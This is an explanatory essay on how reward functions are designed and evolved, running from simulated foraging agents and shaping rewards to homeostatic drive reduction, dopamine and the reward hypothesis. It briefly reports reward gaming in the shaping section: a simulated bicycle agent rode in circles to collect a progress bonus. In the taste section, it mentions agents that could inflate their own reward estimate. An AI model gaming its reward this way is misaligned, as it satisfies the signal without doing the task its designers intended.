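The agent in that model makes one choice and never learns. Singh and colleagues studied a limited agent over a whole life in their 2010 foraging experiment. A simulated bird lived in a three-by-three grid in which each row was a dead-end corridor. A worm lay at the far end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

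Unlike the Q-learning agents in the Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes experiments, the bird planned. It counted what had followed each action in each situation, used the counts as a model of the world, and worked out the best plan under that model after every step. It could plan any number of steps ahead. But its model used only the current observation, so it couldn't represent the fact that a corridor it had just emptied would stay empty until it ate elsewhere.

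The experimenters compared three birds over 200 lives each:

| Reward | Mean number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Fitness-based: 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.51 |
| Best reward found | 408.70 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward usually found one worm and then got stuck. Suppose it had entered the end of the top corridor ten times and found a worm there once. Its model estimated a one-in-ten chance of finding a worm on the next visit. The actual chance was zero, because the new worm was in another corridor. After a thousand failed visits, the estimate would still be about one in a thousand. The estimate for the ends of the other corridors, where the bird had never found a worm, was exactly zero, so the best plan under the model was to keep returning to the top corridor.

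The best reward function was

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps earns about 0.49 from the second term, and repeating it after 20 steps earns about 0.94. Stepping in and out of one corridor therefore pays less than touring all three. The bird's model was still wrong, but the reward led it to keep searching for its whole life, and it still ate worms when it came across them.

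The difference between 1.086 and 408.70 exaggerates the value of the reward. The planner never took random actions once it had a plan, and even a few would probably have freed it from the corridor. The best reward led to almost seven times as many worms as the random bird got, which is a more informative comparison. Singh and colleagues also chose the recency term because they expected it to help, so the search only had to find its weight.

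Sorg and colleagues varied the limits more systematically. In one experiment, they let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, the bird needed to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that ended in a meal. With a planning depth of zero, it moved at random, so the reward made no difference. With a depth of eight or more, the fitness-based reward already led to the best possible behaviour. At depths in between, the recency reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

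They also repeated the hidden-worm experiment with lives of 200,000 steps and added two worlds that the agent could not model accurately. In Dark Room, the agent couldn't tell apart two neighbouring squares in the middle of the grid. With the fitness-based reward, it kept entering the dark squares and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted some chance of coming out on the other. In Windy, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, but the agent's model could not represent that the wind depended on the worm's location. The agent kept trying to push past the fan. In both worlds, the best reward function penalized visits to squares where the model's predictions kept failing and gave a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent learned to take the long way round.

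| World | Random | Fitness-based reward | Best reward | Better agent, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The figures are worms eaten per step. In the hidden-worm world, the better agent remembered which corridors it had checked. In the other two worlds, the better agent took the best route that avoided the troublesome squares.

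The reward functions for Dark Room and Windy were almost interchangeable. The one from Dark Room earned 0.0782 in Windy, and the one from Windy earned 0.0896 in Dark Room. But when Booth and colleagues kept the world the same and changed the learner's settings, the ranking of the reward functions changed almost completely. The two results are compatible because a penalty for confusing places suits an agent with this kind of model wherever it goes, but need not suit a different agent.

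### Limited sensitivity

A reward signal can also be too coarse. Nerve cells can fire only so fast, and an animal may be unable to tell two prospects apart if they feel almost equally good. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) derives two human tendencies from these constraints: we get used to good fortune, and we compare ourselves with others.

In one model, a forager chooses among routes to gather as much fruit as possible. The reward signal is happiness, which depends on the day's haul and ranges from 0 to 1. The forager can't rank two routes if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. The shape of the reward function matters because of this last limit. Without it, any reward that increased with the haul would lead to the same choice.

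Suppose the best route yields 100 pieces of fruit a day on average and the next best yields 98, with luck varying each day's haul by a standard deviation of 10, and the forager can't detect differences in expected happiness below 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 200 pieces, the routes have expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.49, and the forager can't tell which is better. If happiness is instead 1 for a haul of at least 100 and 0 for anything less, the better route reaches 100 on 50 percent of days and the other on 42 percent. Expected happiness now differs by 0.08, so the forager can choose correctly.

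Rayo and Becker prove that the best reward function has this form, a single step from the lowest level to the highest, whenever the distribution of luck's effects has a single peak. As the forager becomes more sensitive to small differences, the best position for the step approaches the expected haul from the best choice. If extreme levels of happiness are physically taxing, the step becomes a smoother S-shaped curve.

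A fixed step would soon stop working. In a drought, the two routes might yield 40 and 38 pieces, and a forager who needed 100 to be happy would be equally unhappy on both. The step has to move down to about 40. When times are good it has to move up again, so a haul that once made the forager happy no longer does.

Where the step should go depends on what best predicts today's haul. If conditions drift slowly, the best predictor may be yesterday's haul, and the forager should be happy only after doing better than yesterday. If conditions change unpredictably but affect everyone alike, the best guide is the average haul of the forager's peers on the same day. If both kinds of change occur, the step should be at

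ŷ(t) = y(t − 1) + [ȳ(t) − ȳ(t − 1)],

where y is the forager's own haul and ȳ is the average haul of peers. The forager is then happy if their own haul has grown by more than other people's. A neighbour's sudden success hurts at first, but the effect fades once that success is part of the baseline. This predicts that living beside someone who has always been richer should be easier than watching someone overtake you.

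People who foresaw these adjustments might hold back today to enjoy tomorrow more. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that evolution could reduce this problem by separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people later experience. This would fit psychologists' finding that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

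In support of an evolved origin, Rayo and Becker note that habituation and comparison with peers appear in young children and in every known culture. This is some evidence that the tendencies are innate, but it doesn't show that a coarse reward signal explains them, because a different limit could produce the same tendencies.

### Limited exploration

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, offer such an alternative. They gave Q-learning agents the reward

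w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ).

Here r is the reward from the task itself, such as 1 for being at the food, and the designer wants the agent to collect as much of it as possible. Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it just took, so the second term measures how far the reward exceeded the agent's expectations. The third term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched over the three weights and the aspiration level.

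In their main experiments, agents moved around a seven-by-seven grid containing food, poison worth −1, and "sinkhole" squares that were hard to leave. The agents could stay at the food in one version. In another, they jumped to a random square each time they reached the food. In a third, they could stay, but the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The average totals of task reward were:

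| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it gave empty squares a negative reward. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an agent on an empty square receives −0.9, so it soon moves to squares it has not tried.

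The expectation term was most useful when the food moved. An agent with only the task reward gradually raised its estimate for staying at the food towards 100. When the food moved, the estimate fell slowly, so the agent kept waiting at an empty square. In a small test world, an agent with both added terms valued the food at only about 1.04, so it soon gave up and looked elsewhere. The reason is that Q-learning with the expectation term alone settles on the same estimates as it would with smaller rewards and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). With γ at 0.99 and w₂ at 0.9, the effective discount factor is 0.52. This makes the agent short-sighted, which helps when the distant future is unreliable.

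The added terms can also hurt. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 is content on any empty square and may never look for food. If the aspiration level is too high, everything the agent tries comes to look bad, and it can settle on a poor policy. In a larger, thirteen-by-thirteen grid where meals were rare, agents with only the comparison term collected 103 on average, while agents that also had the expectation term collected 130. In a simplified version of this grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to its starting point. The estimates there had become so negative that an agent one step from the food sometimes took a three-step detour. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through life raised the average in this version from 132 to 145.

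Comparison didn't help when the options were nearly alike. In one test, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with average payoffs between 0.87 and 1. Over 5,000 choices, the best comparison agents earned about 4,790, and so did agents with the task reward alone. But the comparison agents aspired to 3.5 per choice, so almost every reward they received was negative. Dubey and colleagues, who treat the reward signal as a rough stand-in for happiness, describe these agents as dissatisfied for no benefit. When payoffs drifted constantly, agents with a fixed aspiration level earned 30,880, less than the 32,220 earned by agents without one. Agents whose aspiration level rose steadily earned 34,609.

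Rayo and Becker's theory and this one both explain why people might judge outcomes against expectations, but they differ on when doing so is useful. An animal that had already learned everything about an unchanging environment would gain nothing from more exploration. But if its reward signal were coarse, it would still benefit from a reference point near the best result it could expect. We can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that people get used to good fortune, and both could be.

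### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Changing a reward is risky because the agent may collect the new reward without doing what the old one encouraged. Sorg describes researchers who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a small bonus for moving towards it. The agent rode in circles because it was not penalized for moving away.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of added reward avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

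γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole life, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later step. The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started, so it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form will change the best policy in some environment.

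Suppose the rat that moves between a nest, a passage and a larder has a discount factor of 0.9. The passage has a potential of 0.5, and the other two rooms have a potential of 0. Stepping from the nest into the passage now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, an immediate sign of progress. Stepping back gives −0.5, which is −0.45 after discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. The return for going straight from the nest to the cheese is still 0.9. If the rat received 0.45 for entering the passage and no penalty for leaving, it would never eat, because it could earn about 2.37 by going back and forth forever and only 1.35 by going to the cheese.

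Such *shaping rewards* can make learning much faster. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that they have the same effect on a Q-learning agent as starting its estimates at higher or lower values. This applies to the comparison term in the previous experiments when the aspiration level is fixed, because subtracting a fixed ρ at every step is the same as giving every state a potential of ρ/(1 − γ). For an aspiration level of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, the potential is 90. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one that has no aspiration level but starts with an estimate of 90 for every action, a case of the optimism that also affected the 2009 results. Dubey and colleagues concluded from a separate test that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting values. That may be true of aspiration levels that change, or of the starting values they tried, but for a fixed level in this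 kind of Q-learning the two are exactly equivalent.

Experience eventually overwrites an agent's starting estimates, so the influence of a shaping reward on a learner like this fades. That is fine if the agent's only limit is slow learning in a stable world, but not if the limit is permanent. The foraging bird always followed the best plan in its model, but the model was wrong in a way that more experience could not correct. The theorem holds for any rules for how states follow one another, including the mistaken ones in the bird's model. A shaping reward would therefore have left the model's best plan unchanged, and the bird would have kept visiting the same empty corridor. The recency reward worked because it made a different plan the best one.

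Planners that can look only a few steps ahead are a partial exception. Their sums stop before all the potentials cancel, leaving the potential of the last state they consider. That potential serves as an estimate of what lies beyond their horizon, and it can help them throughout their lives. Even for these planners, Sorg found that the best shaping reward is sometimes worse than the best reward of any form.

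### Why not improve the agent instead?

If a reward only compensates for a defect, repairing the defect might seem better, and several of these experiments support this objection. In the hidden-worm world, the agent that remembered which corridors it had checked ate about 55 percent more than the agent with the best reward. Dubey and colleagues also tested UCB, a better method of exploration that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. In a stable choice among ten distinct options, UCB earned 4,876 with the plain task reward. Q-learning agents earned 4,384 with the task reward, 4,649 with a fixed aspiration level and 4,796 with a changing one. The agents with aspiration levels did better than UCB only after the experimenters shuffled the payoffs, which standard UCB isn't designed to handle.

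Improving an agent has drawbacks. Every extra step of planning takes more computation, and a model that includes the agent's memory of past visits is harder to learn and use. Sorg and colleagues compared improving the agent with improving its reward in Acrobot, a standard task in which an agent has to swing up a two-jointed arm. The agent was a Q-learner that divided the arm's angles and speeds into coarse bins. From many starting points, a better reward, based on the height of the arm's tip, improved performance more than a better number of bins did. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that human brains use an unusual amount of energy, that babies' large heads make birth dangerous, and that children take many years to mature. A change in taste may bring some of the same benefit as a more capable brain, with much smaller drawbacks.

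A designer can also adjust both the agent and its reward, but the two have to fit each other. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, a bonus of 1/3 raised the chance of success from 50 to 52.5 percent for an agent that knew nothing about q. If this agent later learns that q is always 1/3 but keeps the bonus, it will accept every option, because p + 1/3 is never less than 1/3. Learning q therefore lowers its chance of success back to 50 percent.

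## How can bodily needs produce a reward signal?

Rats work harder for food when they are hungry, so their reward signal must depend on the state of the body. If a rat found cheese equally rewarding at every moment, it would keep eating long after it was full. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, published in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), starts from this dependence of reward on bodily state.

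According to Hull, the body regulates internal variables such as temperature and water, and each has an ideal level, or *setpoint*. A departure from the setpoint is a need. The need creates a *drive* to act, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding.

Critics found several things this theory could not explain. Animals often eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. People work for money, and rats work for a light that predicts food, though neither reward reduces a bodily need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but in one experiment they did not learn to run for milk that went straight into the stomach, where it would have met the same need. The theory also did not explain how a hungry animal learns what to do about its hunger.

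### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to meet these objections by joining Hull's idea to reinforcement learning. They describe the body as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each regulated variable, and the setpoint as a second list, H*. Drive is the distance between the two:

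D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

To compute it, raise the gap in each variable to the power n, add up the results, and take the m-th root. When m and n are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. (The 2014 paper gives m = n = 1 for this case, which is a slip. The same researchers' earlier paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, has it right.)

The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings about:

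r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Suppose m and n are both 2, and a rat is 6 units short of food and 8 units short of water. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. A full meal removes the food deficit and lowers the drive to 8, which gives a reward of 2. A full drink instead lowers the drive to 6, which gives a reward of 4. If the rat eats first, drinking then lowers the drive from 8 to 0, which gives a reward of 8. The reward for a drink therefore depends on hunger as well as thirst.

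An ordinary learning algorithm can use this reward like any other. The algorithm accounts for secondary rewards and for how a hungry rat learns to find a meal, which deals with two of the objections to Hull.

### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoint as it can. Writing D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on, the discounted sum of rewards is

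(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ D(Hₜ₊₁).

The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever the animal discounts the future, so the policy with the highest total reward also has the lowest discounted sum of drives. The original proof covers paths that end at the setpoint, but the same algebra works for paths that never end if the drive stays within some limit.

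If γ is 0.9, the hungry and thirsty rat earns 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 by drinking first and 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 by eating first. The formula gives the same totals, 10 − 0.1 × 6 and 10 − 0.1 × 8. Drinking first is better because it removes the larger deficit sooner.

If γ is 1, both orders earn exactly 10. Nearly starving for a month before eating and drinking also earns 10, because the reward lost when drive rises is regained when it falls back. The total reward depends only on the starting and final states. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk on which every climb cancels a descent. They conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy, and offer this as an explanation of why animals do discount.

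That conclusion depends on their definition of reward. If the reward at each step were the negative of the drive, an animal with a finite life would keep its drive low without any discounting. The proof shows only that a learner rewarded for *reductions* in drive must discount. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes a connection with shaping rewards that helps explain why. The fall in drive equals a shaping reward, Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, minus a small penalty, (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁, for the drive that remains. Only the penalty affects which policy is best, and it disappears without discounting (γ = 1).

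The reward also contains no special penalty for death. An animal that dies with a drive of 10 collects the same total as one whose drive stays at 10 forever. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a learner would usually turn back before reaching a dangerous state, because each step away from the setpoint brings a negative reward. In their simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. But these agents moved one unit at a time and could always step back, which isn't true of an animal that eats a poisonous berry.

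### Evidence from behaviour

Experimenters can measure how much an animal wants something by requiring more lever presses for each successive reward until the animal gives up. Rats deprived of food keep pressing for longer, and so do rats working for larger rewards. One need can also reduce the motivation to meet another. Thirst weakens animals' responses for food, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

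The formula reproduces these findings only with certain exponents. With a single need, deprivation raises the value of food only if n is greater than m. When m = n = 2, drive equals the deficit, so a unit of food yields a reward of 1 however hungry the rat is. When n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deficit, so a unit of food yields 19 when the deficit is 10 but only 3 when it is 2. One need reduces the value of satisfying another only if m is greater than 1, as in the worked example, where a thirst of 8 lowers the value of a meal from 6 to 2.

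The same exponents make the animal avoid risk. If drive is the square of the deficit, a guaranteed deficit of 1 produces a drive of 1, while a one-in-ten chance of a deficit of 10 produces an average drive of 10.

Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to fit known results, so these matches are only modest support for their model. Earlier models that multiplied the size of a reward by the level of deprivation also explain why hungry animals work harder. The models' predictions differ for large rewards. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, if the deficit is 2 and drive is its square, eating 2 units of food gives a reward of 4, but eating 5 units gives 4 − 9 = −5, because the animal ends up 3 units too full. In the multiplying models, 5 units are always worth more than 2. Keramati and Gutkin proposed this difference as a test.

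Tolerance to alcohol is better evidence for the role of learning. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the drop shrank over the following days and was gone after eight. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves before the alcohol came.

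Hull's theory can't easily explain this response, because warming up creates a deviation where there was none. But the response makes sense if the animal also considers later deviations. Suppose that alcohol will lower the temperature by 2 degrees at the next step, and that drive is the square of the deviation. Doing nothing produces drives of 0 and then 4, a discounted sum of 3.6 when γ is 0.9. Warming up by 1 degree produces drives of 1 and then 1, a discounted sum of 1.9. Simulated agents with the drive-reduction reward learned to warm up after the cue, and they too overshot when no alcohol followed.

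Other theories can explain the same result. In one, called *allostasis*, the brain predicts a coming need and adjusts the setpoint in advance, and the warming is a reflex that needs no reward. Keramati and Gutkin's theory also predicts that animals can learn arbitrary actions for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether drive reduction can produce realistic diets. They trained simulated four-legged animals to find and eat red and blue food in a walled space, with a reward based on the squared distance from the setpoint and small penalties for effort and poor posture. Species differ in how they cope when the only available food has the wrong balance of nutrients. Some stop eating at the point nearest to their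 ideal intake, some accept an equal excess of one nutrient and shortage of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function. The differences came from their metabolism, which the researchers designed for each pattern. For the second pattern, for example, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. The result shows that a single reward rule is compatible with varied diets, but it doesn't show that real animals use that rule.

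### Hunger, thirst and dopamine

If bodily needs set the reward, signals about those needs should reach the dopamine neurons involved in learning from reward, and several do. The hormone ghrelin, which rises with hunger, increases the activity of dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which indicate stores of fat and carbohydrate, reduce it. Neurons in the hypothalamus that release the chemical orexin respond to food deprivation and excite dopamine neurons. Yoshida and colleagues cite more recent work on thirst, including the discovery of a pathway that carries information about the body's fluid balance from the hypothalamus to a region rich in dopamine neurons.

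These connections show that needs influence dopamine, but not that any part of the brain computes distances from a setpoint and subtracts one from another. A brain that instead multiplied the value of food by hunger would need much the same wiring.

### When taste misjudges a need

Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste, smell and texture to estimate what a mouthful will do for the body. If K is its true effect and K̂ is the estimate, the reward is

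r = D(H) − D(H + K̂),

while the body's state changes by K.

An experiment with thirsty animals supports this separation. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked less as their thirst faded, while the second group never switched. But when the experimenters delivered water by both routes at once, the animals stopped after the same total amount, regardless of how it was split between them. Water had to pass through the mouth to be rewarding, but not to quench thirst.

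This would explain why rats did not run for milk delivered to the stomach. But effects inside the body can also teach an animal what to drink. Yoshida and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

An estimate based on taste can be wrong. On this theory, animals seek saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. An animal that could raise the estimate directly would have even less reason to eat. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines this problem in artificial agents.

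The same explanation does not work for overeating. If rich food tastes more nourishing than it is, the formula implies that an animal that is already full should expect to overshoot its setpoint by more and find the food *less* attractive. So the animal's mistake has to be about how much it needs.

Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the animal's state. When drive is the square of the deficit and each mouthful supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), or as making the animal underestimate how full it is by that amount. For example, if each mouthful supplies 2 units and the bonus is 12, the animal eats as though its setpoint were 3 units higher. In simulations, agents that started out hungry stopped at the setpoint when they had normal food, but settled above it when they had palatable food of equal nutritional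 content. When they had a choice, they preferred the palatable food.

To support the bonus, Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which stimulating opioid receptors in the brain made animals eat more fatty food. But the theory doesn't determine how large the bonus should be, so the bonus describes overeating more than it explains it.

### Liking as an early estimate

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives taste a different role. Researchers distinguish "liking", the immediate pleasure of a food, from "wanting", its power to motivate. They measure an animal's liking by its facial reactions, which opioids affect and dopamine mostly doesn't. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine. Dayan suggests that liking is a quick first guess at a food's long-run worth, and that digestion later supplies the true value on which wanting depends.

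In Dayan's model, the guess works as a shaping reward. A simulated animal has a 30 percent chance of getting a morsel of food, and the benefit, a reward of 1, arrives about ten steps later. Without taste, the animal learns slowly that its starting point is worth 0.3. If a pleasant taste adds a potential of 1 from the first bite until digestion, the animal learns this value much faster. Shaping rewards cancel out, so a wrong guess does no permanent harm.

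Dayan simulated three flavours to show the effect:

| Flavour | Guess from taste | True nutritional value | Learned value over repeated meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly to a high level |
| Very sweet, not nutritious | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays |

To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had run this experiment on animals, so the curves are predictions.

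The two theories differ on overeating. Keramati and Gutkin's bonus is permanent, so tasty food remains attractive to a full animal. In Dayan's model, taste alone can't sustain overeating, because experience cancels the effect of a misleading taste. Dayan cites experiments that separate taste from the gut's assessment of food by letting an animal lick one substance while a tube delivers another to its stomach. They suggest that the gut's assessment drives overeating more than taste does. This is evidence against explaining obesity by deliciousness alone, though Dayan also says that dopamine's precise role is unsettled. Artificial sweeteners, for example, can trigger as much dopamine release in one brain region as sugar does.

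The correction depends on the animal connecting a food with effects that come much later. When experimenters gave animals nourishing and non-nourishing pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often attributed the nourishment to the wrong one. It is even harder for a person who eats a dish with twenty ingredients to connect an effect with the ingredient that caused it.

Dayan also speculates that there may be no separate reward for nutrition. Evolution might instead have supplied an estimate of something like expected lifetime, based on the state of the body, and any change that raised the estimate would feel good. This resembles drive reduction, with expected lifetime in place of distance from a setpoint.

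### Must many needs become one number?

Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines hunger, thirst and every other need into a single drive. Most reinforcement learning relies on a similar assumption, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the *reward hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, any goal or purpose can be well described as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

On one reading the hypothesis is trivially true. If the goal is simply to follow a certain fixed policy, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, a reward of 1 for each action that the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action will do. The hypothesis is more interesting if a goal is a set of preferences about how life goes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a reward based only on the latest experience can then represent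 the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two courses of events, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
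- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that experience.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that every goal meets these conditions. A person may be unable to rank happiness against justice, which violates completeness, and some reasonable attitudes to risk violate independence.

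An animal can have several needs, such as hunger and thirst, and still meet the conditions if it ranks all its options by a single drive, as the rat in the example does. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the difficulty comes from the kind of goal a need represents. Too little water or too much heat is fatal, so they regard needs as limits to stay within rather than quantities to trade against one another.

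Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death on each trip to 1 percent or less. An open field offers 10 units of food at a 2 percent risk, and a thicket offers 4 units at a 0.5 percent risk. The field exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers the thicket. Now suppose it will stay safely at home half the time, whichever place it chooses. The field then provides an average of 5 units at a 1 percent risk, which is within the limit, and the thicket provides only 2 units. The animal now prefers the field, and this reversal violates independence. No single reward can produce it, because adding the same chance of staying at home to both options can't change which has the higher expected reward.

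The argument is valid for goals of this form, but it is unclear whether animals have such goals. Natural selection could favour an animal that accepts slightly more danger for much more food, and a single number can represent that trade-off. A drive that rises steeply near the fatal level would also keep an animal away from that level in most situations. Hamidi and Deacon's separate argument about completeness, that nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, concerns different species rather than the choices one animal faces.

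### Separate values for separate needs

A single number may be a poor basis for learning, even if it can represent an animal's goals at each moment. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that an agent with several reward signals can pursue its current goal while learning what would serve other goals later. An agent that receives only the total of those signals can't readily do this.

In one experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled sweet liquid and another signalled extremely salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then put them into a state that mimics severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. A standard learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it had tasted the salty water again and found it rewarding.

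The model in *Reward Bases* accounts for this by learning a separate value for each type of reward. Each value Vᵢ has its own prediction error, and the animal adds the values together only when it makes a choice:

V = Σ wᵢVᵢ.

The weight wᵢ reflects the animal's current need for that type of reward. Suppose each lever has a learned value of 1 for its own liquid, and the weights are 1 for sugar and −1 for salt. The sugar lever is then worth 1 and the salt lever −1. If salt deprivation changes the weight for salt to 2, the salt lever becomes worth 2, more than the sugar lever, with no new learning.

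Planning with a model of the world could produce the same switch. But fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adapt their behaviour to their needs, and the *Reward Bases* model requires much less computation than planning.

The preliminary evidence from dopamine neurons comes from 19 cells in one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The largest amounts of juice and banana were the monkey's two favourite rewards, so if every cell signalled the same overall prediction error, cells that responded strongly to the picture for one should also have responded strongly to the picture for the other. The correlation between the two responses was close to zero. In 7 of the 19 cells, the effect of value depended significantly on the type of reward. One cell fired less than usual at the picture for the large piece of banana. But overall value affected all 19 cells,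 and most seemed to carry a mixture of signals rather than a single type. The model can still learn the right values from such mixtures.

Adding up weighted values is simpler than computing a drive, but fixed weights are accurate only for small amounts. For the rat with deficits of 6 for food and 8 for water, the drive formula implies weights of 0.6 for each unit of food and 0.8 for each unit of water. The first unit of food reduces drive by 0.57, close to the predicted 0.6. For a full meal of 6 units, the weights predict a reduction of 3.6, but the true reduction is 2 because each mouthful lessens the need for food. An animal that planned a long meal with fixed weights would overvalue the last bites.

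Current need also affects learning more than the basic model implies. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it over an equally tasty alternative that they had first encountered when full. To explain this, *Reward Bases* includes a version in which the current need also scales the prediction error, so the animal learns more about food when it is hungry. Yoshida and colleagues describe a design that moves further from a single reward number, with a separate learner for each need and competition between the learners to control behaviour. In complex simulated environments, this design worked better than a single learner.

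An animal with several needs can take only one action at a time, so it has to compare its options. But it can make that comparison when it chooses, and keep what it has learned about food and water separate until then.

### Where do the setpoints come from?

Drive reduction explains why the same piece of cheese is rewarding before a meal but not after. It doesn't explain why the setpoint for body temperature is near 37 degrees in people, or why a shortage of water should produce more drive than an equal shortage of something else. Hamidi and Deacon object that homeostatic theories leave these matters to evolution, and that a theory deriving reward from setpoints still has to explain where the setpoints come from.

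Keramati and Gutkin accept much of this. They suggest treating the setpoints and the exponents m and n as quantities that evolution adjusts, and say that staying healthy may be only a means to reproduction. For example, a parent that dies protecting its young has failed to maintain its body but may still have raised its fitness.

Some biologists doubt that the body has setpoints. A person's weight might stay steady because opposing influences on it balance, as a lake's level does when inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a balance can still be described mathematically as a setpoint and a drive. That is a fair defence of the formula as a description, but it weakens the claim that the brain uses it to compute reward.

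The dependence on evolution is less of a problem if drive reduction and selection explain different things. In the framework of Singh and colleagues, a setpoint is part of the reward function, so selection can favour one setpoint over another by its effect on fitness. Evolution then has to specify only a few setpoints and the shape of the drive function, rather than the value of every meal in every condition, because a meal's value follows from these and the body's current state. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the shape of the drive function is compatible with the way an animal's chance of survival falls as its body departs from the ideal. If so, it is clear why selection would favour that shape.

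Evolution requires organisms that maintain and copy themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon look for the origin of goals before evolution, in the physics of the first self-sustaining chemical systems. Their account may help explain why living things have goals at all, but it is too general to explain why a rat needs a certain amount of salt. The history of selection on rats and their ancestors is more informative about that need.

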